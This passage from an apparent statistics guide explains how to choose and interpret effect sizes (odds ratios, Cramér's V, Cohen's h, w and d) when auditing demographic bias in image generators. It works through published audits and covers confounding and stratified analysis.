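
An odds ratio of 0.47 means that GPT-image-1 is less likely to draw a man, although it drew men every time. This happens because the correction counts half a woman among about 20 images, a share of 2.4%, which is more than the 1% observed in the larger sample. Jackson and colleagues avoided this problem in the surgery trials by replacing each zero with 0.0001 times the size of the group. For the construction workers, that rule would give an odds ratio of about 101. The estimate is not worth reporting because it depends so much on the choice of correction.

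The difference is one percentage point and needs no correction. Its usual interval is far too narrow, though, because the formula gives a sample of 20 out of 20 a standard error of zero. Wilson's method allows for the possibility that a small sample missed a rare outcome. Intervals based on this method run from 84% to 100% for GPT-image-1's share of men and from about −15 to 2.5 points for the difference. Cohen's h can also be calculated when a count is zero, and is 0.20 here. But its interval, −0.25 to 0.65, includes impossible values, since no share is more than 0.20 above 99% on the arcsine scale.

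An empty category should stay in the table with an upper limit on its share. If no Black faces appear in 100 images, the true share could still be as high as 3.6%.

Leaving out rare categories also inflates the shares of the others. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) describes an audit with ten images per occupation and condition, in which the researchers calculated the shares of Asian, Black and white people after excluding rarer labels. If six of ten people look white and two others have excluded labels, the white share rises from 60% to 75%.

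### Why V depends on the size of the groups

For two groups and a trait with two categories,

V = |p₁ − p₂| × √[g(1 − g) ÷ (m(1 − m))],

where g is the first group's share of the images and m is the marginal share of the trait. The auditor chooses g. V is largest when the groups are about equal, and shrinks towards zero as one becomes much larger than the other.

Gupta and Brown compared GPT-image-1 with the four Stable Diffusion versions on five occupations. They reported 68.5% men for GPT-image-1 and 84.5% for the older models, with V = 0.080, and called the practical difference modest. Their table for the separate occupations implies slightly different totals, with 70 men in 100 images for GPT-image-1 and 1,688 in 2,000 (84.4%) for Stable Diffusion. The reported 68.5% isn't possible with 100 images.

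| Basis | Men, GPT-image-1 | Men, Stable Diffusion | V with 100 and 2,000 images | V with equal groups | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published percentages | 68.5% | 84.5% | 0.092 | 0.189 | 0.38 |
| Counts by occupation | 70.0% | 84.4% | 0.083 | 0.172 | 0.35 |

The published test statistic doesn't match either row. A χ² of 15.61 with 2,100 images gives V = 0.086, while the counts give a χ² of 14.5. Applying Yates's continuity correction, an adjustment for small tables, to the counts gives the published V of 0.080 but a χ² of 13.4. These discrepancies are minor. V is small mainly because GPT-image-1 supplied fewer than 5% of the images.

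Holding the shares at 70.0% and 84.4% and changing only the number of Stable Diffusion images shows how strong this effect is:

| GPT-image-1 images | Stable Diffusion images | V | p-value | Cohen's h, with interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.17 | 0.015 | 0.35 (0.07 to 0.62) |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.08 | 0.00014 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.55) |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.00008 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.54) |

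As the auditor adds images of the older models, the evidence for a difference gets stronger but V gets smaller. If GPT-image-1 had drawn no men in its 100 images, V would have been only 0.45, below the conventional threshold for a large effect, while Cohen's h would have been 2.33. Olivier and Bell point out that, in general, phi can reach 1 only if the two features split the images in the same proportions, and they recommend the odds ratio because it has no such limit.

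The comparison between SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium doesn't have this problem, because each model supplied 2,000 images. The shares of men were 81.0% and 70.1%, which gives h = 0.255, and the published V is 0.126. With groups of equal size, V is usually about half of h unless the shares are close to 0% or 100%.

Ranking the two comparisons by V reverses their order by percentage-point gap. SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium have the higher V (0.126 against 0.080), but their gap is 10.9 points, while the gap between GPT-image-1 and the older models is 14.4. The interval for h is 0.19 to 0.32 for the first comparison and 0.15 to 0.55 for the second, so the data don't establish which gap is wider, and the lower V is not evidence that the second gap is smaller.

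The pooled figures also hide large differences between occupations:

| Occupation | Men, Stable Diffusion | Men, GPT-image-1 | Difference | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 97.5% | 70% | 27.5 points | 0.84 |
| Programmer | 98.8% | 80% | 18.8 points | 0.70 |
| Cleaner | 87.3% | 65% | 22.3 points | 0.54 |
| Nurse | 39.5% | 35% | 4.5 points | 0.09 |
| Construction worker | 99.0% | 100% | −1.0 points | −0.20 |

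With only 20 images per occupation from GPT-image-1, each h has a margin of error of about 0.45. The gap for firefighters is still clearly above zero, and "small" describes it poorly. GPT-image-1 also received only one of the five templates, so some of these gaps could come from that template's wording.

Like the marginal share, V is appropriate when the group sizes mean something, for instance when they match how often users send each prompt.

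### Several categories at once

With more than two categories, a single difference in proportions no longer describes the whole comparison. Cramér's V summarises the full table:

V = √[χ² ÷ (N × (k − 1))],

where k is the number of rows or the number of columns, whichever is smaller. Dividing by k − 1 keeps V between 0 and 1. Cohen's w leaves that step out, so w = V × √(k − 1).

Gupta and Brown published the share of people whom DeepFace labelled white and the share it labelled Asian for each version of Stable Diffusion. The last column combines the four other labels.

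| Version | White | Asian | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 56.7% | 18.0% | 25.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 57.1% | 16.1% | 26.8% |
| SDXL | 60.7% | 13.3% | 26.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 62.0% | 15.2% | 22.8% |
| All four | 59.1% | 15.7% | 25.2% |
| Contribution to χ² | 24% | 51% | 25% |

With 2,000 images per version, χ² is 28.7, w is 0.060 and V is 0.042, with an interval for V from about 0.02 to 0.05. The versions almost certainly differ (p < 0.0001), but the difference is small.

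Neither V nor w shows the direction of a change. Swapping the rows for the oldest and newest versions would leave both unchanged, even though the white share would then fall over time instead of rising. They also don't show which category changed. Gupta and Brown drew attention to the 5.3-point rise in white faces from the first version to the last (interval 2.3 to 8.3), but half of χ² comes from the Asian column, where the share fell to 13.3% in SDXL and then partly recovered. An auditor who reports V should therefore also report the shares, with each category's contribution or its difference in points. This table still doesn't show changes within the combined column, such as a fall in Black faces offset by a rise in Latino faces.

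Chance inflates V because random deviations in any direction add to χ². With two prompts and six equally common categories, V averages about 0.34 for 20 images per prompt and about 0.08 for 400, even if the prompts have identical distributions. A V from small batches therefore needs an interval, or at least a comparison with the value expected by chance.

Cohen's w can also compare one set of shares with a reference distribution. Mucher and colleagues ask a question of this kind when they compare the racial mix of generated people with demographic benchmarks. The formula is

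w = √[sum of (observed share − expected share)² ÷ expected share].

Across all 8,000 Stable Diffusion images, the shares were 59.1% white, 15.7% Asian, 9.7% Black, 8.9% Middle Eastern, 6.0% Latino or Hispanic and 0.7% Indian. The effect size w is 1.17 relative to equal shares of one sixth, which are only an arithmetical reference here. Unlike a correlation, w can exceed 1 when there are more than two categories or the expected shares are unequal.

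Ben-Shachar and colleagues proposed a bounded alternative called Fei, which divides w by the largest value it could take:

Fei = w ÷ √(1 ÷ smallest expected share − 1).

For the six categories, Fei is 1.17 ÷ √5, or 0.52. It reaches 1 only if every image falls into the category with the smallest expected share.

Dividing by the expected share weights rare groups heavily. If a group's share is 4% instead of an expected 1%, this adds 0.09 to w², so w is at least 0.30. The same three-point excess adds only 0.0015 for a group with an expected share of 60%. This may suit an audit focused on small minorities, but it also makes w sensitive to a few labelling errors.

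### Small, medium and large

The labels "small", "medium" and "large" for effect sizes come from Cohen's work on planning experiments, where many researchers had no idea how large an effect to expect. In *A Power Primer*, Cohen (1992) wrote that he intended a medium effect to be one "likely to be visible to the naked eye of a careful observer". He set a small effect to be noticeably smaller than medium but not trivial, and a large effect to be the same distance above medium. He acknowledged choosing these values subjectively.

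| Measure | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's h and Cohen's d | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Cohen's w, and phi | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Odds ratio (Olivier and Bell) | 1.22 | 1.86 | 3.00 |

Cohen advised researchers to use these conventions only when they had no better basis for choosing a value, and warned against taking those for w too literally. Audits have nevertheless treated them as definitive. *T2IAT* (2023), which adapts the Implicit Association Test to generated images, repeats the thresholds for d without evidence of how well they fit images.

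The same gap can be medium by one measure and large by another. The gap between "a person" and "someone" is medium by h (0.75) and by w (0.36), but large by the odds ratio (4.64). Shares of 50% and 86% differ by an h of 0.80, which is large, but a w of 0.39, which is medium. The choice of measure also changes how many images an audit needs. By Cohen's tables, detecting a medium effect between two equal groups takes 126 images in total if the auditor defines "medium" by h, and 87 if by w.

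For tables with more rows and columns, the thresholds for w don't apply directly to V. A medium w of 0.3 corresponds to a V of 0.21 if the smaller dimension of the table is three, and 0.13 if it is six.

These labels don't measure harm. Images of "a king" and "a queen" should differ by the largest possible h, and nobody would object. A shift from 50% to 55% men is below Cohen's threshold for a small effect, but over ten million images it adds 500,000 pictures of men. Similarly, in a large trial of aspirin, the correlation between taking the drug and avoiding a heart attack was only 0.034, but the researchers stopped that part of the trial early because the benefit was clear. How serious a gap is depends on what the pictures show, how people use them and how many people see them.

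### Which measure to use

| Question | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How many more images in 100 show this group? | Difference in proportions | Both shares and an interval |
| How many times as often does the group appear? | Ratio | Both shares, and which category was counted |
| How strong is the association if someone selected the images by trait? | Odds ratio | The four counts, and any correction for zeros |
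| How many images will it take to detect a gap? | Cohen's h | The two shares behind it |
| Which of many gaps stand out most, allowing for common and rare traits? | Cohen's h | The difference in points |
| How strongly do two features with two categories each go together in this set of images? | Phi | The size of each group |
| Do several prompts differ across several categories? | Cramér's V | The full table, the group sizes and each category's contribution |
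| How far are the shares from a stated reference? | Cohen's w, or Fei for a scale from 0 to 1 | The reference shares and the difference for each category |
| Could a group that never appeared still be possible? | Upper limit for its share | The number of images |

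## Effect sizes for traits that are scored

Some traits fall on a scale instead of into categories. A labeller can give each face a skin tone from 1 to 10 or an apparent age in years, and software can score how closely an image resembles a set of reference images. The simplest effect size for such a trait is the difference between the average scores for two prompts, in the units of the scale. Cohen's d divides that difference by a standard deviation:

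d = (mean for prompt A − mean for prompt B) ÷ standard deviation.

A d of 0.5 means the two averages are half a standard deviation apart. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the units, so an auditor can compare a gap in age with a gap in skin tone. It also makes the result depend on how much the images vary in the trait.

### Income wording and skin tone

Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, tested whether words about income change the skin tone of generated people. Their prompts asked for an ID-card portrait of someone in one of 210 occupations, from either a high-income or a low-income family. Each prompt had a basic version and a controlled version, which also asked for no makeup, a neutral expression and a plain background. They generated one image per version on each of three generators, 2,520 in all, and reported 2,515 as usable, although the 15 exclusions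 they list would leave 2,505. GPT-5 mini labelled the faces on the Monk scale, where higher numbers mean darker skin.

| Generator | Mean, high income | Mean, low income | Gap, with 95% interval | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | −1.54 (−1.67 to −1.41) | −1.57 |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | −1.61 (−1.72 to −1.48) | −1.82 |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | −0.79 (−0.95 to −0.64) | −0.70 |

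All three generators drew people with lighter skin for the high-income wording. For Gemini, the variance of the labels (the square of the standard deviation) was 0.67 for high income and 1.26 for low income. The average of the two variances is 0.965, and its square root is 0.98. Dividing the difference in means, −1.54, by 0.98 gives an effect size of −1.57.

The controlled prompts gave smaller gaps on every generator, for example 1.43 tones instead of 1.65 on Gemini. But the confidence intervals for these reductions all included zero, so the extra instructions may have made no difference.

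Averages and d treat the steps of the Monk scale as equal, although the scale only ranks skin tones. Maurya and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions, using the average number of steps that labels would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For Gemini this was 1.54 steps, the same as the gap between the means. The two figures are equal when the whole distribution shifts in one direction.

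### Which standard deviation?

The usual choice is the pooled standard deviation, which combines the variances within the two groups and gives more weight to the larger group. With equal groups, it is the calculation above. Other choices give quite different results for the same 1.54-tone gap:

| Standard deviation of | Value | d |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups, pooled | 0.98 | −1.57 |
| High-income images only | 0.82 | −1.88 |
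| Low-income images only | 1.12 | −1.37 |
| All the images together | 1.25 | −1.23 |

Glass's delta uses only one group's standard deviation. *Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis* explains that researchers in medical trials take it from the comparison group, because a treatment may change how much patients vary as well as their average. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* recommends the same choice when several treatments share one control group. An audit that compares many occupations with one neutral prompt has the same structure. Dividing every gap by the neutral prompt's standard deviation ranks the occupations in the same order as their raw gaps.

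The spread in the last row includes the gap between the two groups, because their means lie on either side of the overall mean. With two groups of equal size, this version of d always lies between −2 and 2.

When the images come in pairs, the auditor can also divide the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, which *Current Research and Statistical Practices in Sport Science* calls d_z. Its value depends on how strongly the paired scores correlate. For a single pair of Gemini images per occupation, d_z would be about −1.1 with no correlation and −2.3 with a correlation of 0.8. Readers can't compare a reported d with other results unless they know which standard deviation it is based on.

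Small samples tend to make d slightly too large, by up to about 4% for samples under 50 according to *PERMUTOOLS*. Hedges' g corrects for this:

g = d × (1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9)),

where N is the total number of images in both groups. With ten images per prompt, a d of 0.80 becomes a g of 0.77. With Gemini's 840 images, the correction changes nothing before the third decimal place. It doesn't make a small sample more precise, though. The 95% margin of error for the ten-image comparison is still about ±0.9.

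### Uniform images give a large d

A generator whose images hardly vary can produce a large d from a tiny shift. Suppose an auditor measures skin lightness from 0 to 100 on two generators:

| Generator | Mean, prompt A | Mean, prompt B | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 65 | 55 | 7 | 1.43 |
| Uniform | 62 | 61 | 0.7 | 1.43 |

The first gap is ten times as wide as the second, but d is the same for both because it measures how well the scores separate the two sets of images, not how different the people look.

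The income audit contains a milder case. With the basic prompts, the gap was almost the same for both models, at 1.65 tones for Gemini and 1.69 for GPT-5 Image Mini. But GPT-5 Image Mini's images varied less, so its d, calculated from the published means and variances, is −2.09, compared with −1.65 for Gemini.

The list of prompts affects the spread too. If Maurya and colleagues had used only office jobs, skin tone would probably have varied less within each income level, and the same gap would have given a larger d. Random labelling errors that average to zero leave the gap between the means unchanged but increase the spread, which makes d smaller.

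An auditor should report the gap in the original units, with both means and standard deviations, before giving d. Readers can judge a gap of six years or one and a half skin tones directly. Gaps in similarity scores are much harder to judge because the scores have no familiar unit.

### The Text-to-Image Association Test

*T2IAT* introduced the Text-to-Image Association Test in 2023, and its d comes from similarity scores. Instead of counting men and women, the test compares images from neutral prompts with images from prompts that name a gender. For science and arts, it works as follows:

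1. Write neutral prompts for both subjects, such as "a person studying physics" and "a person studying poetry".
2. Make masculine and feminine versions by replacing "person" with words such as "man", "boy", "woman" and "girl".
3. Generate ten images from each prompt.
4. Convert every image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The test uses the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions.
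5. For each neutral image, find its average cosine similarity to the masculine images and subtract its average similarity to the feminine ones. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
6. Average these associations over the science images, and subtract the average for the arts images. The result is the association score.
7. Divide the association score by the pooled standard deviation of the images' associations to get d.
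8. For the p-value, run a permutation test as in the original test for words, but re-divide the neutral prompts at random 1,000 times and count larger scores in either direction.

If a neutral image has an average similarity of 0.80 to the masculine images and 0.78 to the feminine ones, its association is 0.02. Six of the eight published tests used pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "rainbow" and "poison", in place of gender words.

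The results are for Stable Diffusion 2.1, a generator from 2022, and are now mainly of historical interest. The last column gives the standard deviation that the score and d imply, and is not in the original.

| Comparison | Reference images | Score | p-value | d | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 0.033 | < 0.001 | 1.492 | 0.022 |
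| Instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 0.015 | 0.118 | 0.528 | 0.028 |
| European American / African American | Pleasant / unpleasant | 0.011 | 0.270 | 0.323 | 0.034 |
| Light skin / dark skin | Pleasant / unpleasant | −0.025 | 0.019 | −1.237 | 0.020 |
| Straight / gay | Pleasant / unpleasant | 0.033 | 0.003 | 1.113 | 0.030 |
| Judaism / Christianity | Pleasant / unpleasant | −0.003 | 0.442 | −0.099 | 0.030 |
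| Science / arts | Male / female | 0.019 | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.098 |
| Careers / family | Male / female | 0.026 | < 0.001 | 0.639 | 0.041 |

Career images were closer to the masculine images than family images were. The negative effect size for skin tone means that images of light-skinned people were closer to the unpleasant images, the reverse of the usual human bias.

The comparison of science with arts has a larger score than the comparison of European American with African American (0.019 vs. 0.011) but a smaller d (0.193 vs. 0.323), because the associations varied almost three times as much in the science and arts images. If they had varied only as much as in the European American and African American images, the score of 0.019 would have given a d of about 0.56.

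*T2IAT* concluded from the science and arts result that the generator had no such bias, but a p-value of 0.200 doesn't show that. Its own check with human viewers suggests there was a bias. Three students looked at 20 neutral images from each set and chose whether "male" or "female" fitted better. They chose "male" for 75% of the science images and 30% of the arts images, a wider gap than for careers and family (75% and 40%). The check used too few images to establish which gap is larger. The students' own stereotypes about science may also have influenced their answers, since they were asked about association rather than who was in the picture.

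The test also mixes two units of analysis. As defined, d is based on the spread of individual images, while the p-value comes from reassigning prompts between the two sides. The skin-tone comparison had nine prompts, such as "light-skinned family", and 90 images on each side. If the images were independent, a d of −1.237 would have a p-value far below one in a million. The published p-value of 0.019 is about what nine independent observations on each side would give.

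### Later versions and criticism

*VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (Sun, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to video. They generated 30 five-second videos for each set and averaged the CLIP embeddings of 20 frames from each. Videos of European Americans were closer to the pleasant videos than those of African Americans were (d = 1.13), and videos of women were closer than those of men (d = 1.07). Across 17 occupations, the effect size for gender had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of men among American workers in each occupation.

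Their d uses the standard deviation of both sets together, as the original test for words did, so it can't exceed 2. *T2IAT* used the pooled version, which has no limit. Flowers against insects gave 1.54 for Sora and 1.49 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which look almost the same. For two equal sets, the conversion is

pooled d = d ÷ √(1 − d² ÷ 4),

so Sora's 1.54 corresponds to a pooled d of about 2.4.

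The version with a limit can also reach its maximum easily. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) points out that with one word in each set, d is always 2 or −2, however small the similarities. If the two associations are 0.51 and 0.50, the gap is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so d is 2.

Larger sets reduce this problem but don't remove it. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, tested job titles on the language model DistilBERT. Stereotypically male and female jobs were more clearly separated in a shorter list than in a longer one, but the shorter list gave a smaller d. They concluded that the test is useful for confirming a bias but not for measuring its size.

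Leaving out the division doesn't solve this, because raw associations aren't comparable between encoders. Schröder and colleagues prove that the largest possible association equals the distance between the averages of the two reference sets, which differs between encoders. This weakens another claim in *T2IAT*, that Stable Diffusion amplified stereotypes already present in the text. For computer programmers, the association with men was −0.0039 in the text embeddings and 0.0186 in the images. The possible range may have been wider for the images, so the two numbers don't show how much the generator added.

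Cosine similarity is also a weaker measure when embeddings are concentrated in a narrow part of the space. In the language model GPT-2, the average similarity between randomly chosen embeddings was 0.997. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, rescaled the embeddings of seven language models so that they varied equally in every direction, then repeated ten standard tests on each model. More than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance, and d rose in some tests and fell in others. These tests used words, so they don't establish how much image results would change.

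### Clothing, objects and backgrounds

An embedding represents the whole picture, so a similarity score may reflect clothing or background rather than the person shown. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, generated images from sets of three prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a person, a woman or a man. The gender word also changed the picture's layout and objects that the prompt had not mentioned, such as the kind of musical instrument.

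In one set of 418 captions, neutral images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 had an average CLIP similarity of 0.820 to the masculine images and 0.805 to the feminine ones. This 0.015 difference is about as large as several of the scores in *T2IAT*. The neutral images also resembled the masculine images more on a measure of visual structure that doesn't involve recognising people, so part of the difference could come from layout and objects.

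A neutral picture of a woman in a laboratory could be closer to the masculine images if laboratories appear in more masculine images than feminine ones. That may still be a stereotype worth reporting, but the similarity score doesn't measure how many women the generator draws. An auditor can check for this by labeling the perceived gender of the people in the same neutral images and comparing the counts with the similarity scores. Cropping the images to the face also helps. Sun and colleagues asked for faces on a gray background, which removes most of the setting, so their results may not apply to ordinary scenes.

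### Gaps in rating points

Human ratings don't rely on embeddings. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, 550 American adults rated attractiveness from 1 to 7 for 760 generated faces and 614 photographs of real people. The images were oval crops without hair, clothing or background. The photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators with at least ten rated images averaged higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points.

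The researchers also scored a much larger set of faces with three automated measures and reported those gaps as d. The table gives the average d for five of the generators:

| Generator | Rated images | Gap in human ratings, with 95% interval | Automated d |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 37 | 2.06 (1.84 to 2.29) | 1.15 |
| GPT Image 2 | 29 | 1.81 (1.52 to 2.10) | 0.65 |
| Midjourney v8 | 59 | 1.62 (1.37 to 1.87) | 0.36 |
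| Midjourney v6 | 33 | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.30) | 0.88 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 26 | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.63) | 1.02 |

Stable Diffusion 3 has the smallest gap in human ratings but the second-largest automated d in this table. The automated measures correlated only moderately with the human ratings (0.48 to 0.61), so the study based its claims about the faces' attractiveness on the human ratings.

The automated d also depends heavily on the photographs used for comparison. On the study's main automated measure, the average d across all 27 generators was 0.06 against one collection of photographs and 1.98 against another. The generated faces and the scoring software were the same, but the two collections differed in the average and spread of their scores.

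The effect size d can show how much two sets overlap. Professional fashion models scored higher than the generated faces, with a d of 0.85 on one measure and 0.60 on another. If both sets followed bell curves with equal spread, about 20% and 27% of the generated faces would score above the median fashion model. The study found that 23% did on average.

### Images, prompts or raters

The unit of analysis affects d as well as its confidence interval. Suppose images from two prompts differ by one rating point on average. Within each prompt, the images' typical ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, and individual ratings of an image vary around its typical rating with a standard deviation of 1.4. With single ratings as the unit, d is 1 ÷ √(0.8² + 1.4²) = 0.62. If the auditor first averages 20 ratings per image, the gap is still one point, but d becomes 1 ÷ √(0.8² + 1.4² ÷ 20) = 1.16.

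When comparing generators, the beauty study averaged the 20 or so ratings of each image before testing the gap, so the unit of analysis was the image. Treating all of the roughly 28,000 ratings as independent would have made the intervals too narrow, as does treating images from the same prompt as independent. An analysis of image averages estimates the gap for a new set of images scored by similar raters. To allow for a different panel of raters as well, a model needs separate terms for the image and the rater.

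The income audit also used the image as its unit of analysis, and each image from a given generator came from a different prompt. But every occupation supplied two images at each income level, and the analysis treated all the images as independent, which Maurya and colleagues list as a limitation. A paired analysis would calculate the gap within each occupation and use the 210 gaps as the data. As with shared templates, this could make the interval narrower or wider, depending on how much the effect of income wording varies between occupations.

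The audit also used only one phrase, about the income of the person's family, and "wealthy" or "badly paid" might have a different effect.

The beauty study also included an experiment in which the participant was the natural unit of analysis. The researchers randomly assigned 570 adults to see job applicants with real, retouched or AI-generated faces. All 570 also rated the same 12 real candidates. Those who had seen AI-generated faces, which the researchers had chosen for their attractiveness, rated these candidates 0.15 points lower for hireability on a seven-point scale than those who had seen real faces (p = 0.042). Participants gave 6,840 ratings of these candidates, but the researchers had randomized only 570 people, so the model included separate terms for the participant and the candidate's face.

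## Separating one prompt feature from others that occur with it

A word can have a large effect size without influencing the images if it tends to appear in the same prompts as another feature that does influence them. This problem, called confounding, is likely in prompts collected from users, because users choose adjectives to suit their subjects.

### A word that does nothing

Suppose a generator draws engineers as men 90% of the time and nurses as men 10% of the time, whatever adjective the prompt contains. An auditor has 1,000 images of each job. The word "confident" appears in the prompts for 80% of the engineers and 20% of the nurses.

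| Job | Images with "confident" | Men | Images without it | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 800 | 720 (90%) | 200 | 180 (90%) |
| Nurse | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 740 (74%) | 1,000 | 260 (26%) |

In the bottom row, the gap is 48 percentage points and Cohen's h is 1.0, well above the conventional threshold for a large effect. The gap within each job is zero, so the 48 points come entirely from the mix of jobs. Engineers' share of the images is 60 points higher with "confident" than without it, and the two jobs differ by 80 points, so the change in mix produces a gap of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

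Confounding can also hide an effect or reverse its direction. If "confident" lowered the share of men by ten points in each job, the pooled share would still be 38 points higher for prompts with the word than for prompts without it.

### Varying the features independently

The best remedy is a factorial design, in which every adjective appears equally often with every job, so that the sets of images being compared contain the same mix of jobs. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Beyond the Prompt*, with five hospital professions and five versions of a portrait prompt: "corporate", "neutral", "aesthetic", "beautiful" and no qualifier. They generated 100 images for each of the 25 combinations on each of six open models, 15,000 in all, and labelled the perceived gender by hand.

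The design assumes the auditor can change one feature without changing another, which is harder for some features than for others. *Beyond Content* (2025), a study of grammatical gender, kept four templates fixed and swapped only the noun, so the noun was the only gender cue in the prompt. But if a masculine noun and a feminine one also differed in meaning, the effect of that difference would still be mixed with the effect of grammatical gender.

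A balanced set of prompts can also become unbalanced after generation. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues combined 3,217 everyday prompts with five neutral openings, such as "a person" and "a colleague", and found that the openings caused no significant overall skew towards either gender. They then removed images that showed nobody, both men and women, or only people of unclear gender, along with prompts that had too few images left. For the generator Flux, about 97% of the occupation images remained, but only 58% of the object images did. Pooling the remaining images would give occupations more weight than they had in the original design. The researchers avoided most of this problem by calculating a share for each prompt.

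### Comparing within strata

If the images already exist, the auditor can divide them into strata, which are groups whose prompts match on the other feature. In the first example, the auditor would compare "confident" engineers with other engineers and "confident" nurses with other nurses. Both comparisons give the correct answer of zero.

The mix of prompts can matter even with real results. In the hospital study, the older model SDXL drew men for 100% of surgeons with no qualifier and 94% with "corporate". For paramedics, the shares were 82% and 72%. Suppose surgeons made up 80% of the "corporate" prompts but only 20% of those without a qualifier, and paramedics made up the rest:

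| Prompts | No qualifier | "Corporate" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 100% | 94% | −6 points |
| Paramedics | 82% | 72% | −10 points |
| Pooled, with the uneven mix | 85.6% | 89.6% | +4 points |

"Corporate" lowers the share of men in both jobs but appears to raise it overall. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

Comparing within strata assumes that the auditor has recorded every feature that matters, and that each stratum contains prompts with and without the word. If "confident" appeared in every prompt about engineers and in no others, no analysis could separate the word's effect from the job's. The strata should be based on the prompts, not on the contents of the images. If "confident" leads the generator to draw more people in suits, and people in suits are more often men, comparing only images with suits would remove part of the word's effect.

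An uneven mix also makes the estimate less precise. With the 2,000 images in the first table, the average gap within jobs has a 95% margin of error of about ±3.3 points. A factorial design with 500 images in each cell would reduce the margin to ±2.6 points, assuming the images are independent.

### Standardising to one prompt distribution

Standardisation combines the strata's results into one share for each version of the feature. The auditor chooses one prompt distribution and, for both versions, uses its weights to average the strata as for a marginal share. With equal weights for surgeons and paramedics, SDXL's standardised shares are 91% without a qualifier and 83% with "corporate". The difference is −8 points, the average of −6 for surgeons and −10 for paramedics. If surgeons made up 80% of the distribution, the difference would be −6.8 points.

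This method needs the same assumptions as comparing within strata, and a defensible choice of weights. The weights change the estimated effect only when the effect differs between strata. For "confident" in the first example, every choice of weights gives an effect of zero. Giving a large weight to a stratum with few images can make the result very uncertain.

### Logistic regression with prompt-level effects

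With many features, the strata become too small to compare one by one. A logistic regression can estimate the effects together by modelling the logarithm of the odds that an image shows a man:

log odds = a + b × confident + job effect + prompt effect

Here "confident" is 1 if the prompt contains the word and 0 otherwise, and b is the word's effect on the log odds after allowing for the job. Raising e to the power b gives an odds ratio. The prompt effect accounts for some wordings producing more men than others with the same features. The model usually treats these effects as random draws from a bell curve, so 100 images of one prompt don't count as evidence about 100 prompts.

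In this form, the regression assumes that the word multiplies the odds by the same amount in every job and that the prompt effects are unrelated to the features. It also needs several prompts for each combination of features. The hospital study has only one prompt per combination, so an unusual result for "a corporate portrait of a surgeon" could come from the combination of features or from that exact wording, and a regression could not separate the two.

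Empty categories cause the same problem here as they do in a simple odds ratio. None of the 3,000 nurses in the hospital study looked like a man, so the log odds for nurses have no finite estimate. The auditor can use a method that shrinks extreme estimates towards zero, or report nurses separately.

Another option is to leave out the prompt effects and widen the standard errors instead. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) does this in an audit of salary recommendations, grouping cases with the same occupation, biography and photo template. Like the cluster bootstrap, this approach needs a reasonable number of groups.

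### Why odds ratios change when groups are combined

An odds ratio can change when the auditor combines strata, even if there is no confounding. In both examples below, the two strata have equal weight with and without the feature:

| Stratum | Men without the feature | Men with it | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 4.0 |
| B | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 4.0 |
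| A and B | 35% | 65% | 30 points | 3.4 |
| Nurses | 10% | 30.8% | 20.8 points | 4.0 |
| Engineers | 90% | 97.3% | 7.3 points | 4.0 |
| Both jobs | 50% | 64.0% | 14.0 points | 1.8 |

The odds ratio is non-collapsible, meaning that its value for the combined group need not be an average of its values for the strata. This happens because pooling averages the shares, and odds are not a linear function of shares. The more the strata differ, the more the pooled odds ratio shrinks towards 1. The difference in proportions doesn't have this problem, and in a balanced design the pooled difference is the average of the separate ones. Cohen's h has the problem, but only mildly here. It is 0.64 in both A and B, and 0.61 when they are combined.

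In the table, the raw odds ratio of 1.8 and the adjusted one of 4.0 both correctly describe the same balanced data, so the difference does not show that the job had been masking most of the effect. Adding prompt-level effects also usually moves the odds ratio further from 1, because it then describes a change within a prompt.

Comparing raw and standardised shares is a safer way to check for confounding. To get the standardised shares, the auditor can fit a regression, predict the share of men for every prompt with and without the word, and average each set of predictions over the same prompts. The gap between the two averages also gives readers a difference in percentage points.

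### When the effect depends on the job and the generator

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Vandewiele and colleagues write that portrait qualifiers can move the share of men from as low as 20% to as high as 80%. This range closely matches SDXL's paramedics, who were men in 20% of images with "beautiful" and 82% with no qualifier. Other combinations moved much less or not at all:

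| Model and job | No qualifier | "Corporate" | "Beautiful" |
|---|---|---|---|
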